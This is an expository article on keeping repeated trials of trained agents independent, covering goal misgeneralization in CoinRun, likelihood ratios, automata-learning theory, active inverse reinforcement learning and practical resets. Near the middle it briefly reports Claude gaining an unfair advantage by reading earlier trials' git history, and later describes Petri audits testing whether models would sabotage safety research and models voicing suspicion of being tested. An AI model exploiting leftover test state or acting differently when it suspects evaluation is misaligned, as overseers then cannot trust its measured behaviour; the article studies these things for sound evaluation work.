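# Trial independence, state resets and carryover effects when repeatedly querying trained agents

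## Trials, state and tests of an agent's goal

Trials of a trained agent are independent if, for a tester who already knows the agent's goal, one response does not help predict the next. A trained agent is a program, usually a neural network, that learned how to choose actions through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers choose what to reward, but the agent may end up pursuing something else, so testers infer its goal by repeatedly putting it in a situation and recording what it does. Each query and the agent's response make up one trial, whether the response is a single answer or a run of a thousand steps. The usual calculations for combining trials assume that they are independent. Independence is easier to arrange with programs than with people, because a tester can copy a program and return it to a saved state. It is also easy to get wrong, because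 stored notes, leftover files and the text of earlier answers can all carry information from one trial into the next.

### The CoinRun agent

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. The standard example uses CoinRun, a small video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting one coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

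The result is several years old, the agents are tiny by present standards, and the fault is easy to fix. The agents got far better at going for the coin once 2% of training levels had a randomly placed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the experimenters spread training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins anywhere. The case is still useful because the agent's goal has two clear candidates, and it is easy to state what the agent would do under each.

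Training could not separate the candidate goals because the coin was always at the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this problem precisely. Given a true goal (here, the coin) and a proxy goal (the end), a level is non-distinguishing if every way of playing that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. An agent can play any number of non-distinguishing levels perfectly without revealing which goal it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for a similar problem, in which a training environment fits two goals at once.

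Even on levels where the coin has moved, counting how often an agent gets the coin can mislead, because an agent heading for the end of the level will often run into a coin on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right got it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental contact by computing how often an agent would touch a coin that it could not see.

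### From choices to odds

A better test puts the coin and the end of the level in opposite directions, with the character starting between them. Suppose that on such levels an agent that pursues the coin (a coin-seeker) heads for the coin in 80% of runs, and an agent that pursues the end of the level (an end-seeker) heads for the coin in 20%. These invented numbers allow for real agents stumbling, getting stuck or swerving away from an enemy. That the agent is a coin-seeker and that it is an end-seeker are two goal hypotheses, meaning candidate accounts of what the agent pursues that are precise enough to predict its choices.

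One run toward the coin is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as probable under the coin hypothesis as under the end hypothesis. That number is the likelihood ratio of the run. A run toward the end has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. If the runs are independent, the ratios multiply, so that after *c* runs toward the coin and *e* runs toward the end:

odds for the coin hypothesis = starting odds × 4^(*c* − *e*)

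Five coin-ward runs out of five favour the coin hypothesis by 4^5 = 1,024 to 1, four out of five by 64 to 1, and three out of five by only 4 to 1. After five out of five, a tester who began with even odds would give the end hypothesis a probability of about 0.1%. A tester who had read about CoinRun and began at 100 to 1 in favour of the end hypothesis would finish at about 10 to 1 in favour of the coin hypothesis.

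The ratio of 1,024 compares only these two hypotheses and doesn't account for any others. Langosco and colleagues ran into this problem. "Move right" and "move to the wall at the end" predict the same behaviour on ordinary levels, so no number of ordinary runs would have moved the ratio between them from 1. The experimenters built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

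Current experiments use the same logic on a larger scale. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then counted which of two objects each agent reached first. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs, so 100 episodes per pair required 27,600 trials for each agent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. In practice, figures such as 80% and 20% would come from counts like these, and interpreting them also depends on the episodes being independent. If an agent picks one object in 80 of 100 independent episodes, the standard error of that 80% is 4 percentage points. If the episodes influenced one another, it could be much larger.

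### The condition, stated exactly

The multiplication needs one thing: given the goal, each response depends on its own query and not on earlier trials. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) has the formal version for experiments in sequence. Write *G* for the goal, *x* for the current query, *y* for the response and *h* for the history of earlier queries and responses. The condition is then

p(*y* | *G*, *x*, *h*) = p(*y* | *G*, *x*)

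An older version comes from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who showed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to infer a reward function from an expert's actions. They assumed that the expert follows a stationary policy, one that does not change over time or with earlier actions and observations. This assumption let them write the probability of a whole record of behaviour as a product, with one factor for each action.

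The condition requires the responses to be independent only given the goal. A tester who doesn't know the goal runs the test to learn about it, so the first run should change the forecast for the second. For example, a tester at even odds expects a coin-ward run with probability 50%. After seeing one, the tester gives the coin hypothesis 80% and expects another with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The condition fails only if the first run would still change the forecast of a tester who already knew the goal.

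The condition also allows the tester to choose the next level based on earlier runs, since the query *x* may depend on the history as long as the response to *x* does not.

When trials are not independent, they still provide some evidence, but the likelihood for each run must take the history into account. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) drops the independence assumption and lets each outcome depend on everything before it. The tester then needs a model of how earlier trials change later ones under each goal hypothesis. Nobody has such a model for most agents, so restoring independence is usually easier.

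### Four places where state lives

State is everything that can affect the agent's next response. A reset returns some or all of it to a saved value before a trial, and a clone is a copy of the agent that starts from the same saved state. The CoinRun agent has little state, but an agent built on a language model has much more because it runs in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions.

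| Place | CoinRun agent | Language-model agent | What a reset must restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's trained numbers | The same | The saved weights, if anything has updated them |
| Context or hidden activations | None that last from one step to the next | The text in front of the model, including its own earlier answers, and the activations computed from it | The same starting text, with nothing left over from earlier trials |
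| Persistent memory | None | Notes or files that the scaffold carries from one session into the next | The notes as they stood at the saved moment |
| Environment | The level | Files, databases, accounts, the machine itself | The same starting files, data and computing resources |

An agent's weights seldom carry effects from one trial to the next because, as GENIIE Lab's *Experimental Design 101* notes, repeated calls to a model do not change its parameters. However, one of the agents in *CoinRun* kept learning in the test environment, without any reward information, so its weights changed between the first test level and the hundredth. Testing such an agent as it was at the start requires reloading the saved weights before each trial.

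For language models, context is the most important state to clear because, as later sections describe, they tend to follow their own earlier answers. Starting a new conversation removes that text. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026), which records hardware signals while a model answers, also restarts the model's server between consecutive trials to clear all stored activations, then waits two seconds (five for the largest model) and checks that the server is ready. The whole machine reboots between the two experimental conditions, partly to remove leftover heat. Heat rarely matters in a test of choices, but things other than the conversation text might still persist between trials.

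Wiping an agent's persistent memory between trials may be the wrong reset. If the agent in use has months of notes, an agent with empty notes is a different subject and may behave differently. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, says the agent under test should work roughly as the one in production does. A faithful reset would therefore restore a saved copy of the notes before every trial.

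Environments differ in how fully a tester can reset them. CoinRun generates each level deterministically from a numeric seed, so reusing the seed recreates the level. Software environments take more care to reset. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for each trial, and reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) left by previous trials. In the physical world, a reset may be impossible without a person. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that common benchmarks reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas a real robot arm can push an object out of its own reach and be unable to retrieve it.

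### Subjects without a saved state

People and animals can't be reset in any of these places. A person who has chosen between two options remembers the choice and may have learned from it by the next one. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that standard methods for inferring a person's rewards assume a stationary policy, while people change what they do as they learn the task. An experimenter can use new people for each condition, which adds differences between people to the data, or put the same people through several conditions and manage the aftereffects through the order of the conditions.

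GENIIE Lab likens a model with a fresh context to an experiment that uses new people, and a model with its history to one that reuses the same people, but warns that the analogy is not strict. It fails because resetting a model gives the same subject every time with no memory of the previous trial, which no human experiment can do. The results of such trials apply only to that agent. To test whether other agents from the same training would behave alike, Langosco and colleagues trained again from several random starting points and found the behaviour consistent.

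### Three ways independence fails

Carryover is the effect of an earlier trial on a later response. The first run changes the agent's state, and the second run starts from the changed state. For example, a CoinRun agent with a notebook might write down after its first run that it went for the coin, then read this before its second. In the extreme case, if the later four runs copy the first, five runs toward the coin are no more evidence than one, and the odds are 4 to 1. A full reset between trials removes carryover, whichever of the four places it travelled through.

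A shared cause can make trials dependent even if no trial affects another. Suppose there is a 1% chance, the same under both hypotheses, that a bug in the test levels has blocked the way to the end, so that any agent heads for the coin. Five runs toward the coin then have a probability of 0.99 × 0.8^5 + 0.01 ≈ 0.334 under the coin hypothesis and 0.99 × 0.2^5 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0103 under the end hypothesis. The ratio is about 32, compared with 1,024 if the bug is ruled out. After ten runs toward the coin, the ratio falls to about 12, because a coin-seeking agent would probably have strayed at least once by then, so the bug becomes a more likely explanation for the unbroken run. Resetting doesn't help, because each reset restores the blocked passage.

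Shared causes are common in tests of working agents. Anthropic's guide gives the example of several trials that fail because the machine has too little memory, and notes that such trials are not independent. The effect can be considerable. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A tester who ran every trial on the smaller machines would see a consistent result and might well mistake it for a property of the agent.

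Complete resets can make repeated trials identical. If an agent always plays its most probable move, and a tester fully restores its state and gives it the same CoinRun level from the same seed, it will make the same run every time. The 80% in the example is how often a coin-seeker heads for the coin across levels, so a second identical run adds no information, and its likelihood ratio is 1. To get new information, the tester can change the query, since CoinRun can generate as many new levels as needed, each from its own seed. A language model that picks its words partly at random is an intermediate case. Asking it the same question again from a clean state gives a new draw, and many draws give a precise estimate of how it answers that question, but they show little about how it would answer a different one.

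## Formal results on what resets and copies reveal

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) examines what an experimenter can learn from one copy of a machine and what requires several. The machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input makes a machine produce an output and move to its next state according to fixed rules. In the most basic problem, the experimenter knows the rules but not the starting state, and tries to find it by choosing inputs and reading outputs. Moore called an experiment on one copy "simple" and an experiment on several copies that start in the same state "multiple".

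### One copy and two copies

Take a machine with three states that accepts two inputs, *a* and *b*.

| Starting state | Output after *a* | Output after *b* | Next state, whatever the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | S1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | S1 |
| S3 | 0 | 1 | S1 |

Suppose the experimenter has one copy and gives it *a*. An output of 1 means that it started in S1. An output of 0 means that it started in S2 or S3, but the machine is now in S1 either way, so later outputs can't distinguish them. If the experimenter gives *b* first, S1 and S2 become indistinguishable in the same way. If the three starting states are equally likely, the experimenter can identify the starting state with certainty only a third of the time, however many inputs follow.

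With two copies, the experimenter gives *a* to one and *b* to the other. The outputs are 1 and 0 from S1, 0 and 0 from S2, and 0 and 1 from S3, so they always identify the starting state. One copy with a reset works just as well, because the experimenter can give *a*, restore the saved state and then give *b*.

An agent can behave like this machine if its first trial overwrites the information the tester wanted. Suppose a CoinRun agent has a notebook that holds one of three instructions, and the agent replaces that instruction with a standard one after its first run. A thousand runs without resets would then contain one run under the original instruction and 999 under the standard one.

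Some machines need more than two copies, but *n* − 1 are enough for a machine with *n* states if, for any two states, some input string produces different outputs. The experimenter gives the first copy a string that separates at least two states and groups the states by their responses. If two states are still in the same group, some other string separates them, and giving that string to a fresh copy adds at least one group. After at most *n* − 1 copies, every state is in its own group.

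If two states respond identically to every possible string, no number of copies will distinguish them. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, call such states equivalent and show how to merge them to get a smallest machine with the same behaviour. An experimenter can determine the initial state of some machines but not others, although the paper sums up the studies that followed Moore as showing that this cannot be done. In one of its examples, a machine with states *s*, *p* and *q*, the string *aab* produces the outputs 0011, 0100 and 1000 from the three states, so one copy is enough to identify the initial state.

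### Learning an unknown machine, with and without restarts

Testers rarely know the rules by which a trained agent's state changes. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin solved a version of the harder problem of learning such rules. Her learner can restart an unknown machine as often as it needs, feed it any string of inputs and read the output at the end. It can also propose a complete model of the machine to a teacher, who confirms it or supplies a string on which it fails.

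The learner keeps a table. Each row is a string that leads from the start to some state, each column is a string to try from there, and each cell holds the output after the row's string followed by the column's. Rows that differ in any cell lead to different states. If adding one input to a row's string produces a row unlike any already listed, the learner has found a new state and adds it. If two rows match but their strings lead to different rows after the same further input, the learner adds a column that separates them. When neither case remains, the table describes a complete machine, and the learner proposes it. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's longest counterexample.

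The learner must restart the machine for each cell, because rows can be validly compared only if all the strings begin from the same state. The learner also never finds states that no string reaches from the starting state. If every restart put the three-state machine in S3, the learner would find S3 and S1 but never S2.

The teacher is harder to arrange, but Angluin showed that random test strings can replace it if a machine that is only probably right on most strings is good enough. Such tests can miss a rare exception. For example, if only one string of 20 binary inputs opens a lock, testing the other 1,048,575 strings would not distinguish it from a lock that never opens.

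Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to do without restarts in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993). A homing sequence is a string of inputs whose outputs identify the machine's final state. In the example with states *s*, *p* and *q*, the single input *a* is a homing sequence. The machine is now in *p* if the outputs before and after *a* are 00, in *q* if they are 01, and in *s* if they are 10.

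The learner runs the homing sequence, records the outputs, and then makes one of Angluin's queries. Whenever the same outputs recur, the machine is in the same state as before, which serves the same purpose as a reset. The learner therefore keeps a separate table for each pattern of outputs. It doesn't need to know a homing sequence beforehand. It starts with a guess and lengthens it if the same query gets two different answers in one table, because this shows that the guess doesn't distinguish two states.

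Every finite machine with fixed rules has a homing sequence. To build one, the experimenter finds two starting states that give the same outputs but end in states that behave differently, then appends a string that tells those end states apart. Each addition splits at least one group of starting states that had given the same outputs, so a machine with *n* states needs at most *n* − 1 additions of at most *n* − 1 inputs each. For 100 states, that is up to 9,801 inputs before every query, and the learner may have to fill 100 tables instead of one.

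Homing also loses information that a reset would keep. After homing, the experimenter knows the machine's current state but may not know the state it started in. In the three-state machine, any single input is a homing sequence because it always leads to S1, but the machine can then never return to S2 or S3. For this reason, Rivest and Schapire assume that every state can be reached from every other. A language-model agent violates that assumption during a conversation because its context grows with each trial, and it doesn't return to an earlier state until something removes the added text.

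### Levels of access

Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, distinguishes levels of access by where a new run may begin. In this field, "state" means only the situation in the environment, such as the character's position in CoinRun, so it is called "environment state" here.

| Level of access | Name in the theory | CoinRun equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the usual start only | Online access | The character always begins at the far left |
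| Restart from any visited environment state | Local simulator access | The tester saves the game midway and replays from there |
| Query any environment state directly | Generative model | The tester puts the character at any chosen spot, visited or not |

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can restart from any environment state it has visited. The learner has a set of candidate functions for the value of each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking the action and then playing as well as possible. They prove that the learner can find a near-optimal policy from a manageable number of runs if the set contains the true value function and the environment has low coverability. Low coverability means that one fixed distribution over environment states and actions roughly covers the places that any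 policy could visit.

Resets help a learner distinguish error from chance. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 0 or an outcome worth 1. The correct value is 0.5, but the squared gap between 0.5 and any single outcome is 0.25. A candidate that is wrong by 0.5 about an action whose outcome is certain has the same squared gap, so a learner that sees each situation only once can't easily tell the correct candidate from the wrong one. If the learner can go back and take the same action 100 times, it can compare 0.5 with the average outcome, which reduces the expected squared gap to 0.0025. SimGolf, the learner in the paper, estimates the values of candidates in this way. Earlier methods without resets correct for chance in other ways, which require a much stronger assumption about the set of candidates.

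The learner can therefore handle Exogenous Block MDPs, problems in which a small hidden state determines everything that matters and the observations also contain irrelevant noise that the learner's actions don't affect. SimGolf is too slow to run in practice, and the paper's faster algorithm needs stronger conditions. The paper also measures its gain against the best existing guarantees for learners without resets, and doesn't prove that no such learner could match it.

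Resets have been proved to help greatly in a neighbouring problem, where a learner tries to match an expert's performance from recorded runs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the worst case the standard algorithms need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of a run. With two actions and 50 steps, that is on the order of 2^50, or about 10^15. Restarting the learner at environment states the expert visited makes the growth polynomial, because the learner no longer has to find those states by trial and error. However, with these resets, the gap between learner and expert grows in the worst case with the square of the run's length, because one early mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went.

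These theorems are about learners that explore an environment, whereas a tester watches an agent that has already finished training. The reasoning about repeated draws still applies directly, since 100 clones that face the same choice show how much of the agent's behaviour is chance. The problem of hard-to-reach places also carries over. If the choice that would reveal an agent's goal comes only at the end of one particular path, a tester who always begins at the usual start may never see it. Putting the agent there directly solves this, but it doesn't show how often the agent would get there by itself.

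### Choosing where to query the agent

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is closer to the tester's problem. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), by Manuel Lopes and colleagues, introduced its active form, in which the tester chooses the situations. Their method starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it on each observed action. It then queries the expert in the environment state where its estimate of the expert's action probabilities is most uncertain.

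The method assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, which chooses actions at random but favours better ones. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in environment state *s*, the probability of choosing *a* is proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)). With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always taking the best action. The 80% and 20% in the CoinRun example would result if heading for the preferred object were worth about 1.39/β more than heading the other way.

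Choosing the most uncertain place can waste queries. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule may keep refining the exact probabilities in a place where the best action is already clear. A later rule by Kweon and colleagues (2023), which looks for runs with the least predictable actions, has a worse fault. One test environment contains a "jail" that the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so the agent picks at random, and the rule selects the jail for every query.

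The CoinRun numbers show that a less predictable response can reveal less about an agent's goal. For a tester at even odds about the goal, a level with the coin and the end in opposite directions has a 50% chance of a coin-ward run, so the response carries 1 bit of uncertainty. A choice among the jail's five equally likely actions carries about 2.3 bits. If the tester knew the goal, the uncertainty would fall to 0.72 bits on the CoinRun level but stay at 2.3 in the jail. A run on the level therefore gives 0.28 bits of information about the goal on average, while a choice in the jail gives none, because its likelihood ratio is always 1.

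This difference is the expected information gain, and a tester can calculate it for each possible query before running any of them. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), a shorter workshop paper, used it to choose where runs should start in small grid environments, and this outperformed random choice and the rules based on unpredictability. One whole run was more informative than one single choice, but spending the same number of steps on single choices, each in a freshly chosen place, was more informative than the run. A human expert may find it tedious to judge dozens of unrelated snapshots, but when the expert is a program, the tester can simply load them, provided that the resets are faithful, which the tester would need to measure.

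Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many queries are enough when the tester doesn't know how the environment works either. With direct access, the tester names an environment state and an action and receives the next environment state and a sample of the expert's action. If the tester spreads queries evenly, the sufficient number is, up to logarithmic factors,

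*H*^5 × *R*² × *S* × *A* / ε²

where *H* is the number of steps in a run, *R* the largest possible reward, *S* the number of environment states, *A* the number of actions and ε the tolerated error. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by 32.

The algorithm AceIRL has to begin at the usual start and can ask for the expert's choice only in states it reaches, yet its worst-case bound matches the one for direct access to any state. This result depends on the paper measuring error by how much reward a policy would lose from the usual start, which hard-to-reach states barely affect. For a tester who worries about rare situations, direct access would be worth more than the matching bounds suggest.

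### Choosing the environment

Choosing environment states doesn't help if the environment can't separate two goals, as in CoinRun levels where the coin is at the end. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the tester choose the environment itself. Experiments can then distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in some environments but not in others. No experiment can distinguish rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor or an added constant, because these changes never affect what an optimal agent does.

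No test can identify an agent with the same reward everywhere, because it is indifferent between all actions and can therefore imitate an agent with any other goal. The guarantee covers only agents whose reward varies.

Their strongest result assumes the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, and it uses two binary searches. Suppose there are *d* environment states, each with its own reward.

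1. To find the best environment state, the experimenter pairs them up and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other member of the pair. The choice shows which has the higher reward. Since all pairs fit in one experiment, each experiment halves the list of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst environment state.
2. For every other environment state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent takes the gamble, the experimenter raises α, and if it stays, the experimenter lowers α. The value at which the agent becomes indifferent gives the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

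The total number of experiments is O(log(*d*/ε)), where *d* is the number of environment states and ε is the tolerated error in each reward. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about seven experiments find the best state, seven find the worst, and seven more find the rewards in between.

The number of experiments is as low as 21 because each one reveals the agent's choice in all 100 environment states at once. To observe all of these choices, a tester would put one clone in each state, so 21 experiments could take up to 2,100 trials. The result also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. If the agent answered each comparison correctly 80% of the time and the tester used the majority answer from five clones, each comparison would be correct about 94% of the time, but all seven steps of the search for one reward would be correct only about 66% of the time.

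Few testers can choose where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed set of environments. They show that always picking the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the remaining possible rewards takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best plan. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes with a highest reward of 10, the lowest error from any single maze was above 5.

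Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea of a menu of environments to agents whose choices are partly random. Their tester first goes through all the environments in turn, since early estimates of the reward are too poor to guide the selection, and then picks the one that adds most to what the earlier runs revealed. They measure the reward someone would lose in any environment on the menu by acting on the estimated reward. After *n* rounds, this loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but the bound on the length of the opening phase does. In their simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

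The guarantees rest on different assumptions about the agent:

| Work | What the tester chooses | Assumptions about the agent | What the work guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues | An environment state | Boltzmann-rational | Nothing formal |
| Amin and Singh | The rules of the environment | Optimal in every environment, with its whole policy visible | O(log(*d*/ε)) experiments when the choice is unrestricted |
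| Lindner and colleagues | An environment state and action, or a path to explore | Optimal, with choices that depend only on environment state and time step | A bound that grows in proportion to the number of environment states |
| Bajgar and colleagues | The start of each run | Boltzmann-rational, with β known | A bound on the expected number of runs needed for a reliable policy |
| Villin and colleagues | One environment from a fixed menu | Optimal apart from a known degree of randomness, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features | Error roughly proportional to 1/*n* |

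None of these assumptions lets the agent remember earlier trials. In the workshop paper's formula for expected information gain, the probability of the next run first depends on the reward, the starting point and all earlier runs, but the next line of the derivation drops the earlier runs. Dropping them assumes the independence condition p(*y* | *G*, *x*, *h*) = p(*y* | *G*, *x*) from the previous section, and the guarantees need that condition or something close to it.

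### When the policy depends on history

How an agent with memory acts may depend on everything that has happened to it so far, so a tester who wants to query it directly has to specify a whole history along with the environment state. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If there are *q* possible queries and *r* possible responses, there are (*q* × *r*)^*k* histories of *k* trials.

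Suppose the CoinRun agent's notebook records the kind of level and the direction taken in each run. With four kinds of level and two directions, each run has 8 possible entries, so there are about a billion possible histories after 10 runs and about 10^18 after 20. Text allows far more, since a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10^50 possible contexts of only ten pieces.

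The bound from Lindner and colleagues is proportional to the number of environment states. If each history has to count as a separate state, ten remembered runs multiply the bound by a billion, which weakens the guarantee.

The formula O(log(*d*/ε)) does not carry over to an agent with a billion possible histories, because two of its conditions fail. Each experiment would have to show the agent's choice after every history, so the tester would need a billion clones. The experimenter would also have to build actions that lead from any history to any other, including shorter ones, which is impossible if the agent keeps a full record, because it can only add to it. The number of histories would add little to the formula itself, since finding the best among a billion candidates takes only about 30 halvings.

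The bound from Villin and colleagues depends on the number of reward features, not directly on the number of histories. An agent with carryover violates the assumption that its runs in each environment are fresh draws from one policy. Villin and colleagues do allow for an agent that is slightly suboptimal, which adds an error proportional to its shortfall. Agents trained to learn across episodes are an even harder case, because training has rewarded them for letting earlier trials change later ones.

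Resets let the tester hold one history fixed, though they don't reduce the number of possible histories. If every clone starts from the same saved notebook, the history *h* is the same in every trial, and the tester can multiply the results together as in the memoryless case. The conclusion applies to an agent with that notebook. To find out whether it holds with other notebooks, the tester has to repeat the test with them, perhaps using a sample of those the agent has accumulated in normal use. Such a sample gives good evidence about common histories but very little about rare ones.

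With language models, the tester can go further and write the history directly into the context, including answers the model never gave. This is easy, but the tester may end up studying situations that the model would not have created.

The number of histories matters less if the agent forgets most of them. A notebook that holds only the last direction taken has two possible contents, and all histories that lead to the same contents are equivalent in the sense Calude and colleagues use. The agent is then a small machine, and methods like Angluin's become feasible again. But it is hard to know that the memory really is that small. Suppose an agent seeks the coin except after one particular sequence of ten earlier results, each of them left or right. A tester who tries 100 of the 1,024 possible sequences at random has about a 91% chance of missing the exception. Only knowledge of how the agent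 works, such as the code that limits what the notebook can hold, would rule out such an exception.

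## Measurements of resets and repeated runs

The theorems about restarts assume that a reset restores the earlier state exactly. In practice, a reset restores only what the tester's software saves, and researchers have measured what goes wrong when it saves too little. They have also dealt with the opposite problem, in which a complete reset makes every run identical.

### Restoring a simulator

Atari games are among the easiest environments to reset. Researchers train and compare game-playing agents in the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the Atari 2600 console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the console's 128 bytes of memory and the joystick inputs are enough to determine what comes next. A tester can copy the memory partway through a game, load the copy later, send the same inputs and see the game continue the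 same way.

Resetting a physics simulator exactly can require saving more than the positions and velocities of its objects. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, calculates contact forces by successive approximation and starts each calculation from the previous answer. If a tester restores only positions and velocities, the calculation starts from a different guess and can reach a slightly different answer, which can change whether a robot hand drops a cup.

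If the environment uses random numbers, the saved state must also include the state of the random number generator. Restoring the generator reproduces the same random events, so testers can check a reset by restoring the state twice, sending the same actions and comparing the results. They also need to be able to restore the state with a new seed, to sample what else the agent might have done from the same situation.

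### Restoring a conversation

Language-model services usually keep nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold sends the whole conversation each time, so a tester can reset the model by sending the same text again. The tester can also insert an answer the model never gave (a prefill), or cut the conversation back to an earlier message and continue differently (a rollback).

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that relies heavily on rollback, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the target's tool calls, and a third model scores the transcript. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the tool's current documentation, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings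 and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll back the conversation and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, leaving out the savings. The first version is no longer in the target's context, but the auditor's context still includes everything it saw on the abandoned branch.

The independence condition allows earlier responses to influence the next query, so the auditor's memory doesn't by itself violate it. However, two branches are rarely exact repeats of the same trial. No real code runs, so if the target opens the same file on both branches, the auditor generates the contents each time, and the second time it has the target's reaction to the first version in memory. To repeat a trial exactly, the tester has to resend the recorded text. Meridian Labs has added a check to Petri that raises an error if a replay departs from the recorded steps.

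Rollback also makes results harder to count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used Petri to check whether four models would sabotage safety research. The auditor often rolled back when the target refused a task or mentioned that it might be in a test, so the researchers measured each behaviour on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over all branches.

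These measures can differ widely. Suppose a target voices suspicion on 20% of branches, and the auditor rolls back each time, up to a limit of three branches. The target then voices suspicion on at least one branch in 20% of audits, on 11% of branches in the average audit, and on the last branch in only 0.8% of audits. Souly and colleagues use the last-branch figure to measure how well the auditor can find a branch without suspicion. In this example, that figure is 25 times lower than the target's own rate of suspicion per branch.

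### Resets that leave something out

Some game-playing agents use a recurrent network, whose hidden activations carry a running summary of past observations. A training program stores stretches of past play, each with the hidden activations from its start, and later trains the network on each stretch starting from those activations. By then the weights have changed, so the current network would have produced different activations from the same observations.

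In 2019, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this mismatch in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and called it recurrent state staleness. Their agent, R2D2, reduced it with a method called burn-in, which runs the current network over the opening part of each replayed stretch of experience to rebuild its hidden activations, then trains it only on the rest. Burn-in can't rebuild the memory of anything that happened before the stretch began. Running the network over every observation since the start of the episode would remove the staleness completely, but *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that this can be infeasible for long episodes.

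A tester who compares an agent at several stages of training can run into the same problem by loading one set of saved activations into every version. Saving the observations and running each version over all of them is safer. A test needs far fewer replays than training does, so the extra computation is usually manageable.

Resending the same text to a hosted language model may not reproduce the original conditions, because the server's load can differ and the tester can't see it. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

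Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

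The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects how the chips split up their sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from a different text.

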